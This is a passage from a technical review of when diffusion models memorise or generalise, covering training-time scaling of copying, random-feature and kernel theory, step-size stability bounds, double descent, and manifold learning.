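Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on photographs of faces from CelebA, reduced to 32×32 pixels and converted to greyscale. The training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 images, and the main network had 4 million parameters. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using a fixed learning rate and batches of up to 512 images. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images, computed FID against test images and counted copies with the 1/3 rule.

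FID, a measure of sample quality where lower is better, reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps regardless of training set size, and then stayed flat. Copies appeared after about 300N steps, where N is the number of training images, or roughly 307,000 steps for 1,024 images. A network trained on 1,024 images made no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47 per cent of its samples were copies at 1.62 million. For 128 images the formula gives 38,400 steps, so copying starts before the samples are good.

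For 32,768 images, the formula puts the onset of memorisation at 9.8 million steps. The researchers trained that network for 11 million steps, and its test loss was still close to its training loss. Because training ended so soon after the predicted onset, it is unclear from this run whether the network lacked the capacity to memorise or needed more time.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a simpler network and data from two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions, to check that the result was not specific to photographs or U-Nets. Because they knew the true distribution, they could estimate the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from it instead of relying on FID. The divergence fell almost to zero on a timescale that did not depend on N, while the copy rate was still zero. Both later rose together, at a time proportional to N.

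Repetition is the obvious explanation for the delay. With a batch of 512 images, a network sees each training image 512τ/N times in τ steps. At τ = 300N, that is about 154,000 times whatever the size of N, as expected if copying began after a fixed number of views.

To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so that after τ steps a network had seen each image τ times. For 128 to 512 faces, τ_mem still grew in proportion to N, so networks with more training images needed more views of each one before they copied. The experiments with Gaussian clusters also used full batches, with up to 4,096 examples, and gave the same scaling. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart varied the batch size from 8 examples to all 128 in a small network and found almost no change in τ_mem. Together these results rule out the number of views per example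 as the explanation.

The scaling law is more informative about when copying starts than about how common it becomes. Bonnaire and colleagues' curves for different N coincide only after each is divided by its final copy rate, which also depended on N. This helps explain Gu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. They trained for the same number of epochs at every N, which means the same number of steps per image if the batch size stays fixed. If larger training sets only delayed copying in proportion to N, all their networks would have reached the same stage of memorisation, yet far fewer samples were copies with 5,000 images than with 1,000. Larger training sets must also have slowed or limited copying once it began.

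Wider networks reach both stages sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues compared base widths W of 16, 32 and 64, which correspond to 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, and found

τ_gen ≈ 3,000,000/W,  τ_mem ∝ N/W

Doubling the width halves both times, so they are equal at nearly the same training set size, about 300 faces, for all three networks. The shorter times agree with the rectangle experiment, in which larger networks also started copying sooner.

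### A network whose training can be solved exactly

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a *random-feature* network, which has the form

s(x) = (1/√p) A f(Wx/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the data, p is the number of hidden units and f is a nonlinear function such as tanh. The first-layer weights W are random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights A. The data come from a single Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, and each noise level has its own network.

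Because the output is linear in A, the squared loss is quadratic in A and its gradient is linear. With very small steps and A = 0 at the start, training follows

A(τ) = A_∞ (I − exp(−cUτ)),  c ∝ d/p

where A_∞ is the minimiser of the training loss. The matrix U has p rows and columns. Each entry is the product of two hidden units' outputs, averaged over all noisy versions of the training examples. Along an eigenvector of U with eigenvalue λ, the weights approach their final value in a time of about 1/(cλ), or p/(dλ) up to a constant. The eigenvalues of U therefore determine the whole course of training.

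In high dimensions, the output of each hidden unit behaves like a linear function of x plus a remainder that acts like independent random noise. The linear part depends on only d coordinates, which all p units share, so it contributes d large eigenvalues of order p/d to U. The remainder gives each training example its own random pattern across the hidden units. When p is much larger than N, these N patterns are nearly perpendicular. Each pattern has a squared length of order p and a weight of 1/N in the average, so it contributes an eigenvalue of order p/N.

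| Number of eigenvalues | Typical size | What the network learns | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | p/d | Linear functions of x | About 1 |
| N | p/N | Patterns specific to training examples | About N/d |
| p − N − d | A small constant | Nothing that affects either loss | None |

The true score of Gaussian data is a linear function of x, so the network can learn it from the d large eigenvalues alone. This takes a time τ_gen, which doesn't depend on N or p. The N smaller eigenvalues give a second time, τ_mem, which is proportional to N. Between τ_gen and τ_mem, the training and test losses are equal to leading order. After τ_mem, the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises.

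τ_mem grows exactly linearly with N only when p is much larger than N. At low noise, the smallest of the N eigenvalues is proportional to (√(p/N) − 1)². With p = 64d, increasing N from 4d to 16d divides this eigenvalue by nine, so τ_mem grows ninefold instead of fourfold.

Bonnaire and colleagues derived the eigenvalues with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, but showed that a rigorous calculation gives the same equations. The choice of data is a greater limitation, because the score of real images is not linear and some of its details may correspond to small eigenvalues. The two groups of eigenvalues may therefore not separate so cleanly for real images.

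### When even endless training does not memorise

George, Veiga and Macris rigorously analyse the same network at the end of training in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*. At low noise, the learned score is close to the true one when p is well below N. Its error rises rapidly around p = N, and for larger p the network approaches the empirical score. Since p is the number of hidden units and each has d output weights, the threshold is at dN trainable weights, one for every coordinate of every training example.

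This was tested by adding noise about half as strong as the variation in the data to training examples and having the network remove it. When there were more training examples than hidden units, none of the 5,000 runs per setting returned to a training example. When there were fewer, the network often copied training examples if it had been trained with 50 noise draws per example.

The number of noise draws per example affects memorisation because it determines how much of space the loss constrains. With one draw per example, George and colleagues found no memorisation even for p > N, and adding hidden units beyond that point reduced the error. The loss then constrains the network at only N points, as in supervised learning, so benign overfitting becomes possible again. With unlimited draws, the same network memorises. U-Nets trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, also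 copied more when more noise draws were used per image, if the networks were large compared with the training set.

Bonnaire and colleagues' calculation averages over all possible noise from the first step, and memorisation is still delayed. So early stopping cannot work mainly by reducing the number of noise draws the network sees, although it does reduce them in ordinary training, which draws new noise at every step.

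Putting these results together, Bonnaire and colleagues divide the plane of N and p into three regimes:

- **Memorisation:** N is so small that copies appear before the samples are good. For their U-Nets, this means fewer than about 300 faces.
- **Dynamical regularisation:** the network can memorise its training set, but it generates good new samples if training stops between τ_gen and τ_mem.
- **Architectural regularisation:** N exceeds a threshold N*(p), beyond which the network cannot represent the empirical score and does not memorise however long it trains. In the random-feature model, N* = p.

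They mapped part of this plane for the U-Nets by finding the smallest training set that gave no copies at τ_gen, 3τ_gen and 8τ_gen. The boundary moved to larger N with longer training, and they expect it to settle at N*(p). Under the linear law alone, it would keep moving up forever, since doubling the training time doubles the number of images a network can copy. Limited capacity presumably stops it, but training to 8τ_gen is too short to show this.

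### Why the delay grows with N in other networks

The random-feature calculation depends on Gaussian data and a frozen first layer. Favero and colleagues give a simpler argument that applies to any kernel K that depends only on the distance between two inputs. To memorise yᵢ, the network has to learn the pull towards it, so they ask how strongly the operator T acts on a function of that shape. Their test function, a *scorelet*, is

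φ(x) = u·(x − yᵢ) near yᵢ, fading to zero beyond a distance of order σ

where u is any direction of length one. The strength of T on this function is ⟨φ, Tφ⟩/⟨φ, φ⟩, where ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f times g over the noisy training points. Two things make it small. T averages over all the noisy training points, but only one in N comes from yᵢ, which gives a factor of 1/N. Also, φ has opposite values on opposite sides of yᵢ, so the constant part of the kernel cancels. Only the change in K over a distance of order σ remains, and this is proportional to σ^ν for some power ν. The time needed is therefore about

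τ_mem ~ N/σ^ν

The power ν is 1 for wide ReLU networks and 2 for random features. The population score has no factor of 1/N because every training point helps the network learn it, so the time needed to learn it does not grow with N.

A two-layer ReLU network with 8,192 hidden units, trained on Gaussian points in 64 dimensions, closely matched the prediction. τ_mem was proportional to N at a fixed noise level and to 1/σ at fixed N. Favero and colleagues found the same scaling when they changed the starting weights so that the hidden units adapted during training, a case the theory does not cover.

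*First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) analyses the same delay with a matrix that compares training inputs, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues used one that compares the network's parameters. The paper points out that, for a quadratic loss, the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a constant factor.

The kernel argument has two gaps. First, the strength of T on a scorelet is an average over several eigenvalues, so its inverse is only a lower bound on the time needed to learn the slowest part of the pull. A network may be able to copy after learning only the faster parts. Second, the argument assumes noise so low that the noisy versions of different training examples do not overlap, but copying depended on intermediate noise levels in the experiments that switched between denoisers during sampling. The argument therefore explains the linear growth in the time needed to fit the empirical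 score better than it explains when the first copies appear.

### The same delay in much larger networks

Favero and colleagues observed the delay in U-Nets with about 500 million parameters. They trained the networks on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps and generated 32,768 images at each checkpoint. The training and validation losses fell together, then separated at a time roughly proportional to the number of training images, and the copy rate began to rise. By the end of training, the copy rate ranged from 1 per cent for the largest training set to 100 per cent for the smaller ones. Marion and Wu's later CIFAR-10 experiments also showed that models memorised earlier when trained on fewer images.

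The network trained on 16,384 images had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies when training stopped at τ_mem. Further training worsened the FID, even though only 1 per cent of the final samples were copies. FID was measured against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, so overfitting to the smaller training set could worsen it long before most samples became copies.

The researchers found the same linear scaling when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned images, and in a 165-million-parameter transformer for text. The text model fills in masked characters instead of removing Gaussian noise, so the delay is not specific to Gaussian noise.

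They also trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from both, starting from the same noise. The two networks produced nearly identical images until τ_mem, after which each network's images became closer to its own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who trained for 1,000 epochs, had needed 100,000 faces for such agreement. With early stopping, 2,048 were enough, although some of the generated faces were inconsistent.

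### What a network has learned when it stops

There is no exact test of whether a newly generated face is right, so Favero and colleagues used an artificial grammar. The grammar starts with one of 16 hidden symbols and replaces it with one of four permitted pairs of symbols. It replaces each of those symbols in the same way, then repeats the process once more, which gives a string of eight symbols. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and they allow 16 × 4⁷ = 262,144 different strings. A program can check every generated string for broken rules and compare it with the training set.

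Earlier work by Favero and others showed that a network needs about 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 training strings to learn all the rules. With 256 training strings, the network produced valid strings only once it had begun to copy its training data. With 16,384, at least 85 per cent of the strings it produced were valid after about 4,096 steps, well before copying began. When training stopped at 32,768 steps, this network used all the rules about equally often and nearly independently, so its output had the right distribution as well as the right form.

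Stopping early prevents copying, but it does not let a network learn rules for which it has too little data. In a test on a longer grammar, with five rounds of replacement, the networks had 1,024 training strings, while learning all the rules takes about 10,000. Before copying began, they learned the rules that govern neighbouring symbols but not those that connect distant parts of a string. Until then, two networks with separate training sets learned almost the same function. Errors in the deeper rules fell only when the networks started copying whole training strings, which obey every rule.

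### When to stop

Developers commonly stop training when the loss on held-out data, the test loss, is lowest. Bonnaire and colleagues found that at every N the test loss began to rise some time before the first copies appeared, because a network has to overfit the empirical score considerably before it can reproduce an image. Stopping at the minimum would therefore have avoided copies in their experiments. They measured the test loss at a single low noise level, about σ = 0.14 in the notation used here. Kaiser and Kollmann found the largest gap between training and validation error at intermediate noise, so when a developer notices the rise may depend on the noise levels at which they measure the loss.

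The network may already depend on its particular training examples when the test loss reaches its minimum. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds two phases before that point in training on structured data. In the first, the network learns the same function whichever examples it receives. In the second, the function begins to reflect the particular sample, even though the test loss is still falling. Similarly, in the music models described earlier, training and held-out excerpts were already distinguishable in the first epochs. A developer who wants to protect the privacy of the training data may therefore need to stop before the test loss reaches its minimum.

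Waiting for the first copies is also risky because a network that generates no copies may still generate poor samples. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* calculates the whole course of training for kernel-like networks in high dimensions. The training loss nearly vanishes after a time that grows as a power of the dimension, but memorisation takes longer than any such power. During the long interval between the two, the learned score is far from the true one, and the network generates neither good samples nor copies.

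A developer can also predict the stopping time from smaller experiments. Favero and colleagues measured τ_mem on CIFAR-10 subsets of at most 2,048 images, fitted a power law and extrapolated to 16,384. Their prediction was within 12 per cent of the measured value. The method requires the same network and training settings in every experiment, because the number of steps per image before copying begins varies greatly between settings. The 500-million-parameter network had begun to copy by 16 steps per image, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues' much smaller network took about 300.

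Part of that difference may come from the optimiser. Bonnaire and colleagues used SGD for the faces, while Favero and colleagues used Adam, which scales the step separately for each parameter and is the usual choice for diffusion models. On the two Gaussian clusters, Adam produced the same two phases as SGD in far fewer steps, and τ_mem was still proportional to N. Favero and colleagues compared the two optimisers, each at its largest stable learning rate. In a two-layer network, Adam changed τ_mem by a constant factor. On a grammar with 2,048 training strings, copying began after about the same number of steps with both. The scaling therefore holds for both optimisers, but a stopping time measured with SGD may be much too late for Adam.

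At 16 steps per image, memorising a billion images would take 16 billion steps, which supports Marion and Wu's view that large models finish training before τ_mem. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the training sets in these experiments and applies only to images that occur once. In the kernel argument, an image that appears k times has a weight of k/N instead of 1/N, so the network learns the pull towards it k times as fast. An image with 1,000 copies could therefore be memorised in a thousandth of the time, which fits the finding that most of the images large models copy are repeated in the training data.

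## Do step size and batch size keep training away from the memorising solution?

Early stopping prevents memorisation only if a developer ends training in time. Large steps might prevent it however long training lasts, because gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that is too narrow for its step size. The memorising solution may be such a minimum, since the empirical score becomes very steep as the noise falls.

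### Why large steps cannot settle in a narrow valley

Take a single parameter θ and the loss ½λθ², which has its minimum at θ = 0. The second derivative λ measures the *sharpness* of the minimum. The gradient is λθ, so a step of size η replaces θ by

θ′ = (1 − ηλ) θ

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means

λ < 2/η

With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At λ = 19 the factor is −0.9, so θ jumps from one side of the minimum to the other and gets closer each time. At λ = 20 it jumps back and forth at a constant distance from the minimum. At λ = 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps θ is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start. With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, so the largest eigenvalue must not exceed 2/η. Theorists call this requirement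 *minimum stability*.

Small batches tighten the limit. Suppose the sharpness varies from batch to batch with mean λ and variance v/B, where B is the batch size. Each step then multiplies the average of θ² by (1 − ηλ)² + η²v/B, which is below 1 only if

λ + v/(Bλ) < 2/η

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) applies the 2/η limit to a quadratic approximation of the network's loss, which holds only near a given point. When the sharpness exceeds this limit, training on the approximation diverges, but real training often continues. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the sharpness tends to stay near 2/η while the loss falls on average. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) also reports that training on the quadratic approximation typically diverges quickly while real training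 remains stable. A network that cannot settle at a sharp minimum might therefore still move around near it.

### From a steep score to a sharp minimum

Sharpness describes how the loss responds to the parameters, whereas the steepness of the empirical score describes how a function responds to x. Wu, Marion, Biau and Boyer connect the two in *Taking a Big Step*. They study two-layer ReLU networks of the form

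s(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, ±x + bᵢ)

with m hidden units. Each unit adds a kink of size |aᵢ|/m to the graph of s. Moving a large kink slightly sideways changes the output at every point on one side of it, so the loss is very sensitive to bᵢ if many noisy training points lie on that side.

To turn this into a bound, they define a weighted version of the total curvature from Chen's analysis, V = ∫|s″(x)| π(x) dx. The weight π(x) is larger towards the middle of the data and zero outside their range. When the loss is close to zero, the sharpness is at least about 4V/m. Their updates use the step mη, so the stability limit is 2/(mη), and a stable minimum must satisfy approximately

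V ≤ 1/(2η)

For the two training examples at −1 and +1, the exact score has a total curvature of 2/σ⁴. Nearly all of it is close to the midpoint, where the weight is 1/4, so V ≈ 1/(2σ⁴). A network can therefore settle at the exact score only if η is at most about σ⁴, which is 0.0001 when σ = 0.1.

The step-size limit depends on what the network outputs. The same calculation gives σ³ for a network that predicts the noise and σ² for one that predicts the clean example. At σ = 0.1, these are 0.001 and 0.01. A step that is too large for learning the exact score may therefore be small enough for learning the equivalent denoiser.

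### What the large-step theorem proves

Wu and colleagues prove a general result under the following assumptions:

- The data are one-dimensional, and the N training points are at least Δ apart.
- The network learns the score at a single noise level σ, which must be small enough for the given training points. In particular, σ can be at most about Δ/8.
- Training changes the biases bᵢ and the output weights aᵢ, which have a maximum size A. The input weights stay at +1 or −1.
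- SGD ends at a local minimum that is stable under the quadratic approximation.

The formulas here omit the factor by which the paper shrinks the data, which is close to 1 at low noise. According to the theorem, if η exceeds about 4,096σ²/(N²Δ), the loss at this minimum cannot be arbitrarily close to the loss of the empirical score.

The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on V. Stability implies that V is at most about 1/(2η). For the lower bound, as in Chen's proof, any function with a sufficiently low loss must have a slope close to −1/σ² near each training point, but the slope cannot stay negative all the way to the next one. The slope therefore changes by about 1/σ² between neighbours, and adding up these changes shows that V is at least of order N²Δ/σ². Both bounds can hold only if η is small.

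The theorem guarantees only a tiny distance from the empirical score. Its lower bound on the excess score loss is

πN⁵Δ³/(2³⁶ √e A⁴σ⁴)

where π is the number. For the network to be able to represent the empirical score, the researchers suggest a maximum weight A of at least 1/σ⁶, which makes the bound proportional to σ²⁰ or smaller. With 20 points spaced 0.1 apart and σ = 0.01, it is below 10⁻⁴⁶. A network that generalised perfectly would have an excess of about 1/σ², or 10,000.

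The lower bound on V also applies to any function with a score loss of at most 1/(16Nσ²). But a network can exceed this limit and still copy. For 20 equally spaced points, the limit is 0.003/σ². Chen's ramp with κ = 2 has a loss of about 0.011/σ², yet about 96 per cent of its samples end on training examples. The theorem therefore shows that large steps prevent an exact match with the empirical score, but not that they prevent copying. It also applies only at very low noise, whereas in the experiments that switched between denoisers, copying depended on intermediate noise levels.

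The proof allows the step size to vary as long as it never falls below some positive minimum. A schedule that reduces the step size to zero eventually removes the protection. The same argument applies to gradient descent on the exact loss, so it does not depend on gradient noise. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar, 2026) instead uses gradient noise to explain how training avoids memorisation, but it uses "memorisation" to mean that a model repeats the same or similar outputs for long stretches of training.

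### Small networks with large steps

Wu and colleagues tested how step size affects two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units. They used more epochs for smaller steps, so that networks trained with small steps would not stay further from the minimum just because they had moved less.

With 20 points from a standard Gaussian, the learned score came closer to the empirical score as the learning rate was lowered from 0.5 to 0.01. Larger learning rates led to flatter minima, as the theory predicts, and the results in ten dimensions followed the same pattern. The theorem does not cover these experiments. At σ = 0.57, one of the noise levels tested, it applies only if neighbouring points are at least 5.6 apart, but 20 standard Gaussian points typically span less than 4.

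They then trained diffusion models on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Training with a learning rate of 0.05 for a million epochs gave samples close to the training points, while training with a learning rate of 2 for 20,000 epochs gave samples closer to the true distribution. The product of learning rate and epochs was similar in both cases, which makes this better evidence for an effect of step size than a comparison at equal epochs.

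However, the choice of data favours large steps. Limiting V pushes the score towards a straight line, and the best linear score generates a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training data. The large-step network's samples were close to such a Gaussian. On data with several clusters, a nearly linear score would avoid copying but generate the wrong distribution. The researchers note that their results do not guarantee that larger steps produce better samples.

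In another experiment, they kept the learning rate at 0.5 and raised the dimension from 2 to 1,000. The samples resembled the training points less as the dimension grew. They attribute this to the wider spacing between points. Because they used only one learning rate, the experiment does not show how much of this change depends on the large learning rate.

### Bounds that depend on the training algorithm

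A different kind of theory concerns how much the learned score depends on any one training example. Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models*, consider training once on a dataset and again after replacing one of its examples with a fresh example y′. They call the training algorithm *score stable* with constant ε if the root-mean-square difference between the two learned scores on noisy versions of y′ is at most ε.

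This constant limits the gap between training and test loss. The first network never had access to y′, so its average loss on noisy versions of y′ is the test loss. The second network trained on y′, so its average loss there is the training loss. It follows that

|√(test loss) − √(training loss)| ≤ ε

where both losses are averages over random datasets.

To bound ε for SGD, they assume weight decay, *gradient clipping* (which shortens any gradient above a fixed length), and a network whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. They also assume that the batch is much smaller than the dataset and that the step size at step k is at most η₁/k, for some constant η₁. Up to factors that do not depend on N, B or the number of steps τ, they find

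ε² ≲ B τ^γ / N,  with γ < 1

The two training runs can use the same random batches, so they stay identical until a batch includes the replaced example, which takes about N/B steps on average. After that, clipping and smoothness limit how fast the runs separate.

For networks whose gradients change quickly with the parameters, γ is close to 1. The bound is then roughly proportional to Bτ/N, the number of passes through the data. Like the linear growth of τ_mem with N, this bound allows longer training on larger datasets. However, the required step sizes shrink so quickly that, even at the largest values allowed, the first million add up to only about twice the sum of the first thousand.

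A second bound allows a constant step size and stops growing with τ. To derive it, Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian and acts in every direction of parameter space that changes the network's function. The noise then tends to bring the two runs back together. Smaller steps and more noise draws per example weaken this effect, which makes the long-run bound grow exponentially. The bound also contains a factor of about p/N, the ratio of parameters to training examples. This factor is more than 5,000 for 93 million parameters and 16,384 images, so the bound is too large to be useful for a network of that size.

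A small gap between training and test loss does not guarantee good samples, because an algorithm that ignores its data has no gap. A network also cannot achieve a small gap by matching the empirical score. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in most practical settings, no network can be close to both the empirical and the population score unless N grows exponentially with the data dimension. This is because a function can be close to both scores only if the scores are close to each other.

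### Four sweeps on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu, who helped prove the large-step theorem, later examined step size and batch size in U-Nets, as part of the CIFAR-10 experiments that also varied network size and training set size. They trained with the Adam optimiser and gave the networks the class labels. They measured fidelity with FID and the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, which compares two sets of image features along many one-dimensional projections. They defined best fidelity as the lowest sliced Wasserstein distance before memorisation began.

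| What they varied | Values | Start of memorisation | Best fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048; 4,096; 8,192; 16,384 | Later, in proportion to N | Better with more images |
| Parameters (millions) | 3; 8; 26; 93; 201 | Earlier in larger networks | Better in larger networks |
| Batch size | 16; 32; 64; 128 | Fewer steps with larger batches, in inverse proportion | Better with smaller batches |
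| Learning rate | 0.00001; 0.00005; 0.0001; 0.0004 | Later, relative to learning rate × steps | Better with larger rates |

Copying also became common more slowly in larger training sets once it had begun. Batch size had almost no effect on this speed.

The batch-size result conflicts with earlier evidence. In Marion and Wu's experiment, memorisation began after about the same number of passes through the data at every batch size. Favero and colleagues found that it began after almost the same number of steps, so larger batches allowed more passes before memorisation. The two experiments used different networks and data, so it is unclear why the results differ. The number of passes may still matter in some settings.

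Raising the learning rate 40-fold did not make memorisation happen 40 times sooner. Marion and Wu relate this to the edge of stability, where larger steps no longer speed up training in proportion. Their largest learning rate, which was close to the point where training diverges, delayed memorisation in these networks but did not prevent it. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because it covers SGD and these networks were trained with Adam.

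The stability theory's 2/η limit determines where training can end, but the improvement in fidelity came earlier. The best samples appeared before memorisation, while the network's weights were still changing. Once memorisation had begun, learning rate and batch size had little effect. Marion and Wu conclude that the field needs a theory of the path that training takes.

Gradient noise could be part of such a theory. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* explains that its strength depends on η/B, which increases with larger steps and smaller batches. Weight averaging may also matter. Marion and Wu kept a running average of the weights over roughly the last 10,000 steps. With 2,048 images, that is about 78 passes through the data at a batch size of 16 but 625 at a batch size of 128. If they sampled from the averaged weights, as is usual, the large-batch samples came from weights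 averaged over many more passes, which may have affected their quality.

### Distances that fall, rise and fall again

FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance fell, rose and fell again. During the rise, the network had a low training loss but generated images far from the true distribution. Marion and Wu had expected the generated images to approach the true distribution until memorisation began and then move away.

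This *double descent* appeared in the distances to both the training and the test images. Ordinary overfitting would have separated the two distances, so Marion and Wu attribute the pattern to the dynamics of training. Copying could explain the second fall, because copies of real images score well on both distances, but not the rise before it. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learned to denoise some noise levels faster than others, but they found no clear pattern when they split the loss by noise level. They point out a similar rise and fall in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curves for faces. They did not find double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may depend on the dataset or the training settings.

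Double descent more often refers to a test error that falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. In supervised learning, the second fall accompanies benign overfitting. When Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues trained diffusion models of different sizes to convergence on part of CIFAR-10, they found that the test error fell and then rose with model size, but did not fall again.

*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) did find a second fall in test loss when each training image had a fixed number of noise draws, M. In its random-feature model, the test loss starts rising at about N hidden units and peaks at about NM. Ordinary training uses around 2,000 draws per image, which puts the peak at very large network sizes. Beyond the peak, the test loss falls again but settles above its earlier minimum.

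They explain this high final loss by the same implicit regularisation that makes overfitting benign in supervised learning. Among the functions that fit all the noisy training examples, training tends to find one that also works well on new noise. In a diffusion model, a function that works well on new noise added to the same training images is closer to the empirical score, so this preference leads the network towards memorisation. With early stopping, their large U-Nets outperformed unregularised U-Nets of every size.

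## Does a model that does not copy its data generate the true distribution?

A network that does not copy its training data has avoided learning one wrong function, the empirical minimiser. But many other functions make no copies, and most of them generate the wrong distribution. Marion and Wu want researchers to focus on what a network learns before it starts to memorise.

### Averages and correlations come first

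In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) tested which properties of photographs a denoiser uses at each stage of training. They trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and measured its loss on test images and on "clones" drawn at random from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the photographs. The clones matched the photographs in the average brightness of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels, but contained no objects.

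For about the first 1,000 steps, the network denoised the clones as well as it denoised real images. A denoiser that is linear in x would also do equally well on both, because its expected squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of the data. After that, the loss on real images fell below the loss on the clones, so the network had begun to use more complex statistics. The order was the same for photographs of faces.

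Sampling with the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, draws images from the same Gaussian as the clones. A network that stopped learning at this stage would therefore generate cloudy patterns that don't copy the training images but don't look like photographs either.

To explain the order, Bardone and colleagues analysed d-dimensional data with two special directions, u and v. The data are Gaussian along u, with a larger variance than elsewhere. They are non-Gaussian along v but have the ordinary variance there, so v cannot be identified from the covariance. The denoiser has a single hidden unit, whose weight vector w has length one and starts in a random direction, so its overlap α with either special direction is initially about 1/√d. In each step, the overlap with u grows on average by an amount proportional to α, while the overlap with v grows by an amount proportional to α³.

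A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, which gives a starting α of about 0.03 and an α³ of about 0.00003. This signal is so weak that the randomness of individual training examples outweighs it for a long time. Bardone and colleagues prove that the network finds u after slightly more than d examples (d log² d is enough) but needs at least about d³ to find v, which is about a billion examples for d = 1,024.

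Their U-Net went beyond the Gaussian statistics far sooner than this. They suggest that the two kinds of structure are linked in real images. If the strengths of the patterns u and v in an image are positively correlated, the covariance also contains information about v, and the network can find both patterns after a nearly linear number of examples, provided that w starts with overlaps of the same sign.

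The theory uses a fresh example in every training step, so the network has nothing to memorise. The theory explains the order of learning but not how much a network learns before it begins to copy. In the grammar experiments described earlier, networks trained on too few strings began to copy them before learning the long-range rules.

### The surface before the density

Realistic images occupy a tiny part of pixel space. If they lie on a smooth surface, a model has to learn where the surface is and how probability is distributed along it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, show that at low noise the score depends far more on the surface than on the density. Let P(x) be the point of the surface nearest to x. Close to the surface,

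log p_σ(x) ≈ −‖x − P(x)‖²/2σ² + log p(P(x)) + H(x) + constant

where p is the density along the surface and H depends on its curvature. The gradient of the distance term grows as 1/σ² when the noise falls, whereas the gradient of the density term stays the same size.

If the data lie on the unit circle with density proportional to exp(cos θ) at angle θ, the most likely point is 7.4 times as likely as the least likely. This variation in density contributes at most 1 to the length of the score. By comparison, at σ = 0.01, the score at a point one standard deviation away from the circle has a component of 100 towards it. A network that learned a uniform density instead would have a score wrong by at most about 1 and a denoiser wrong by at most σ². This would add no more than σ⁴, or 10⁻⁸, to a training loss of about 10⁻⁴, so the loss at this noise level is almost the same for both densities.

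Li and colleagues state the separation in terms of the distribution that a model generates. Let E be the largest difference between the score of that distribution and the true score.

- If E grows more slowly than 1/σ² as σ goes to zero, the samples concentrate on the surface.
- If E shrinks to zero, the samples also have the right density.
- If E only settles at a constant size, the samples can have any smooth density on the surface.

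The theorem assumes a smooth, closed surface of finite extent and a smooth density that is positive everywhere on it.

Li and colleagues trained a network on points from an ellipse and applied random corrector steps at σ = 0.01 until the distribution of the samples stopped changing. The final distribution differed substantially from the true density.

An ordinary sampler is less vulnerable because it acquires its proportions at higher noise, where the density is easier to learn, before it reaches low noise. In the circle example, a score error of 1 along the circle at every noise level below 0.1 moves a sample by at most about 0.005 under the deterministic sampler. Errors in the low-noise score therefore need not make the proportions wrong, but that score cannot be relied on to correct proportions that are already wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not track how errors accumulate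 along a sampling path.

Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, extend the idea to finite training sets. A model achieves *coverage* at a scale δ if it gives every patch of the surface with radius δ at least a fraction c of that patch's true probability, where c does not depend on the number of training examples, N. On a surface of dimension m, the training examples leave gaps of about N^(−1/m), so a model that only reproduces them cannot cover the surface at a finer scale. The table gives the rates that Shen and colleagues prove, where β is the number of derivatives the surface has.

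| Quantity | Size, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Error in the position of the surface | N^(−β/m) |
| Error in finding the nearest point on it | N^(−β/2m) |
| Scale at which the model covers it | N^(−β/4m) |
| Gaps between training examples | N^(−1/m) |

The model covers the surface more finely than the training set does if β is greater than 4. With m = 10, β = 8 and N = 50,000, the formulas give 0.11 for the model and 0.34 for the training set.

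These rates depend on dividing the noise range at a fixed level σ₀. The network fits the empirical score closely above σ₀, but below it only has to move each point to roughly the nearest place on the surface. Each sample is thus a training example that noise has displaced and the network has moved back to a different point on the surface. These samples fill the gaps between training examples, but their distribution is a blurred version of the true one. Shen and colleagues show that learning this blurred distribution takes much less data than learning the true one.

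Coverage alone does not guarantee novelty or fidelity. For example, a model that outputs training images 90 per cent of the time and otherwise samples from the true distribution has coverage with c = 0.1 at every scale.

The theorem also assumes that, below σ₀, the network's score points towards a smooth m-dimensional surface that passes through all the training examples. This excludes the empirical minimiser, whose score points towards individual training examples. Shen and colleagues call the assumption arguably their most important restriction. They support it with experiments in which the learned score aligned with the direction to the surface early in training, before the model began copying.

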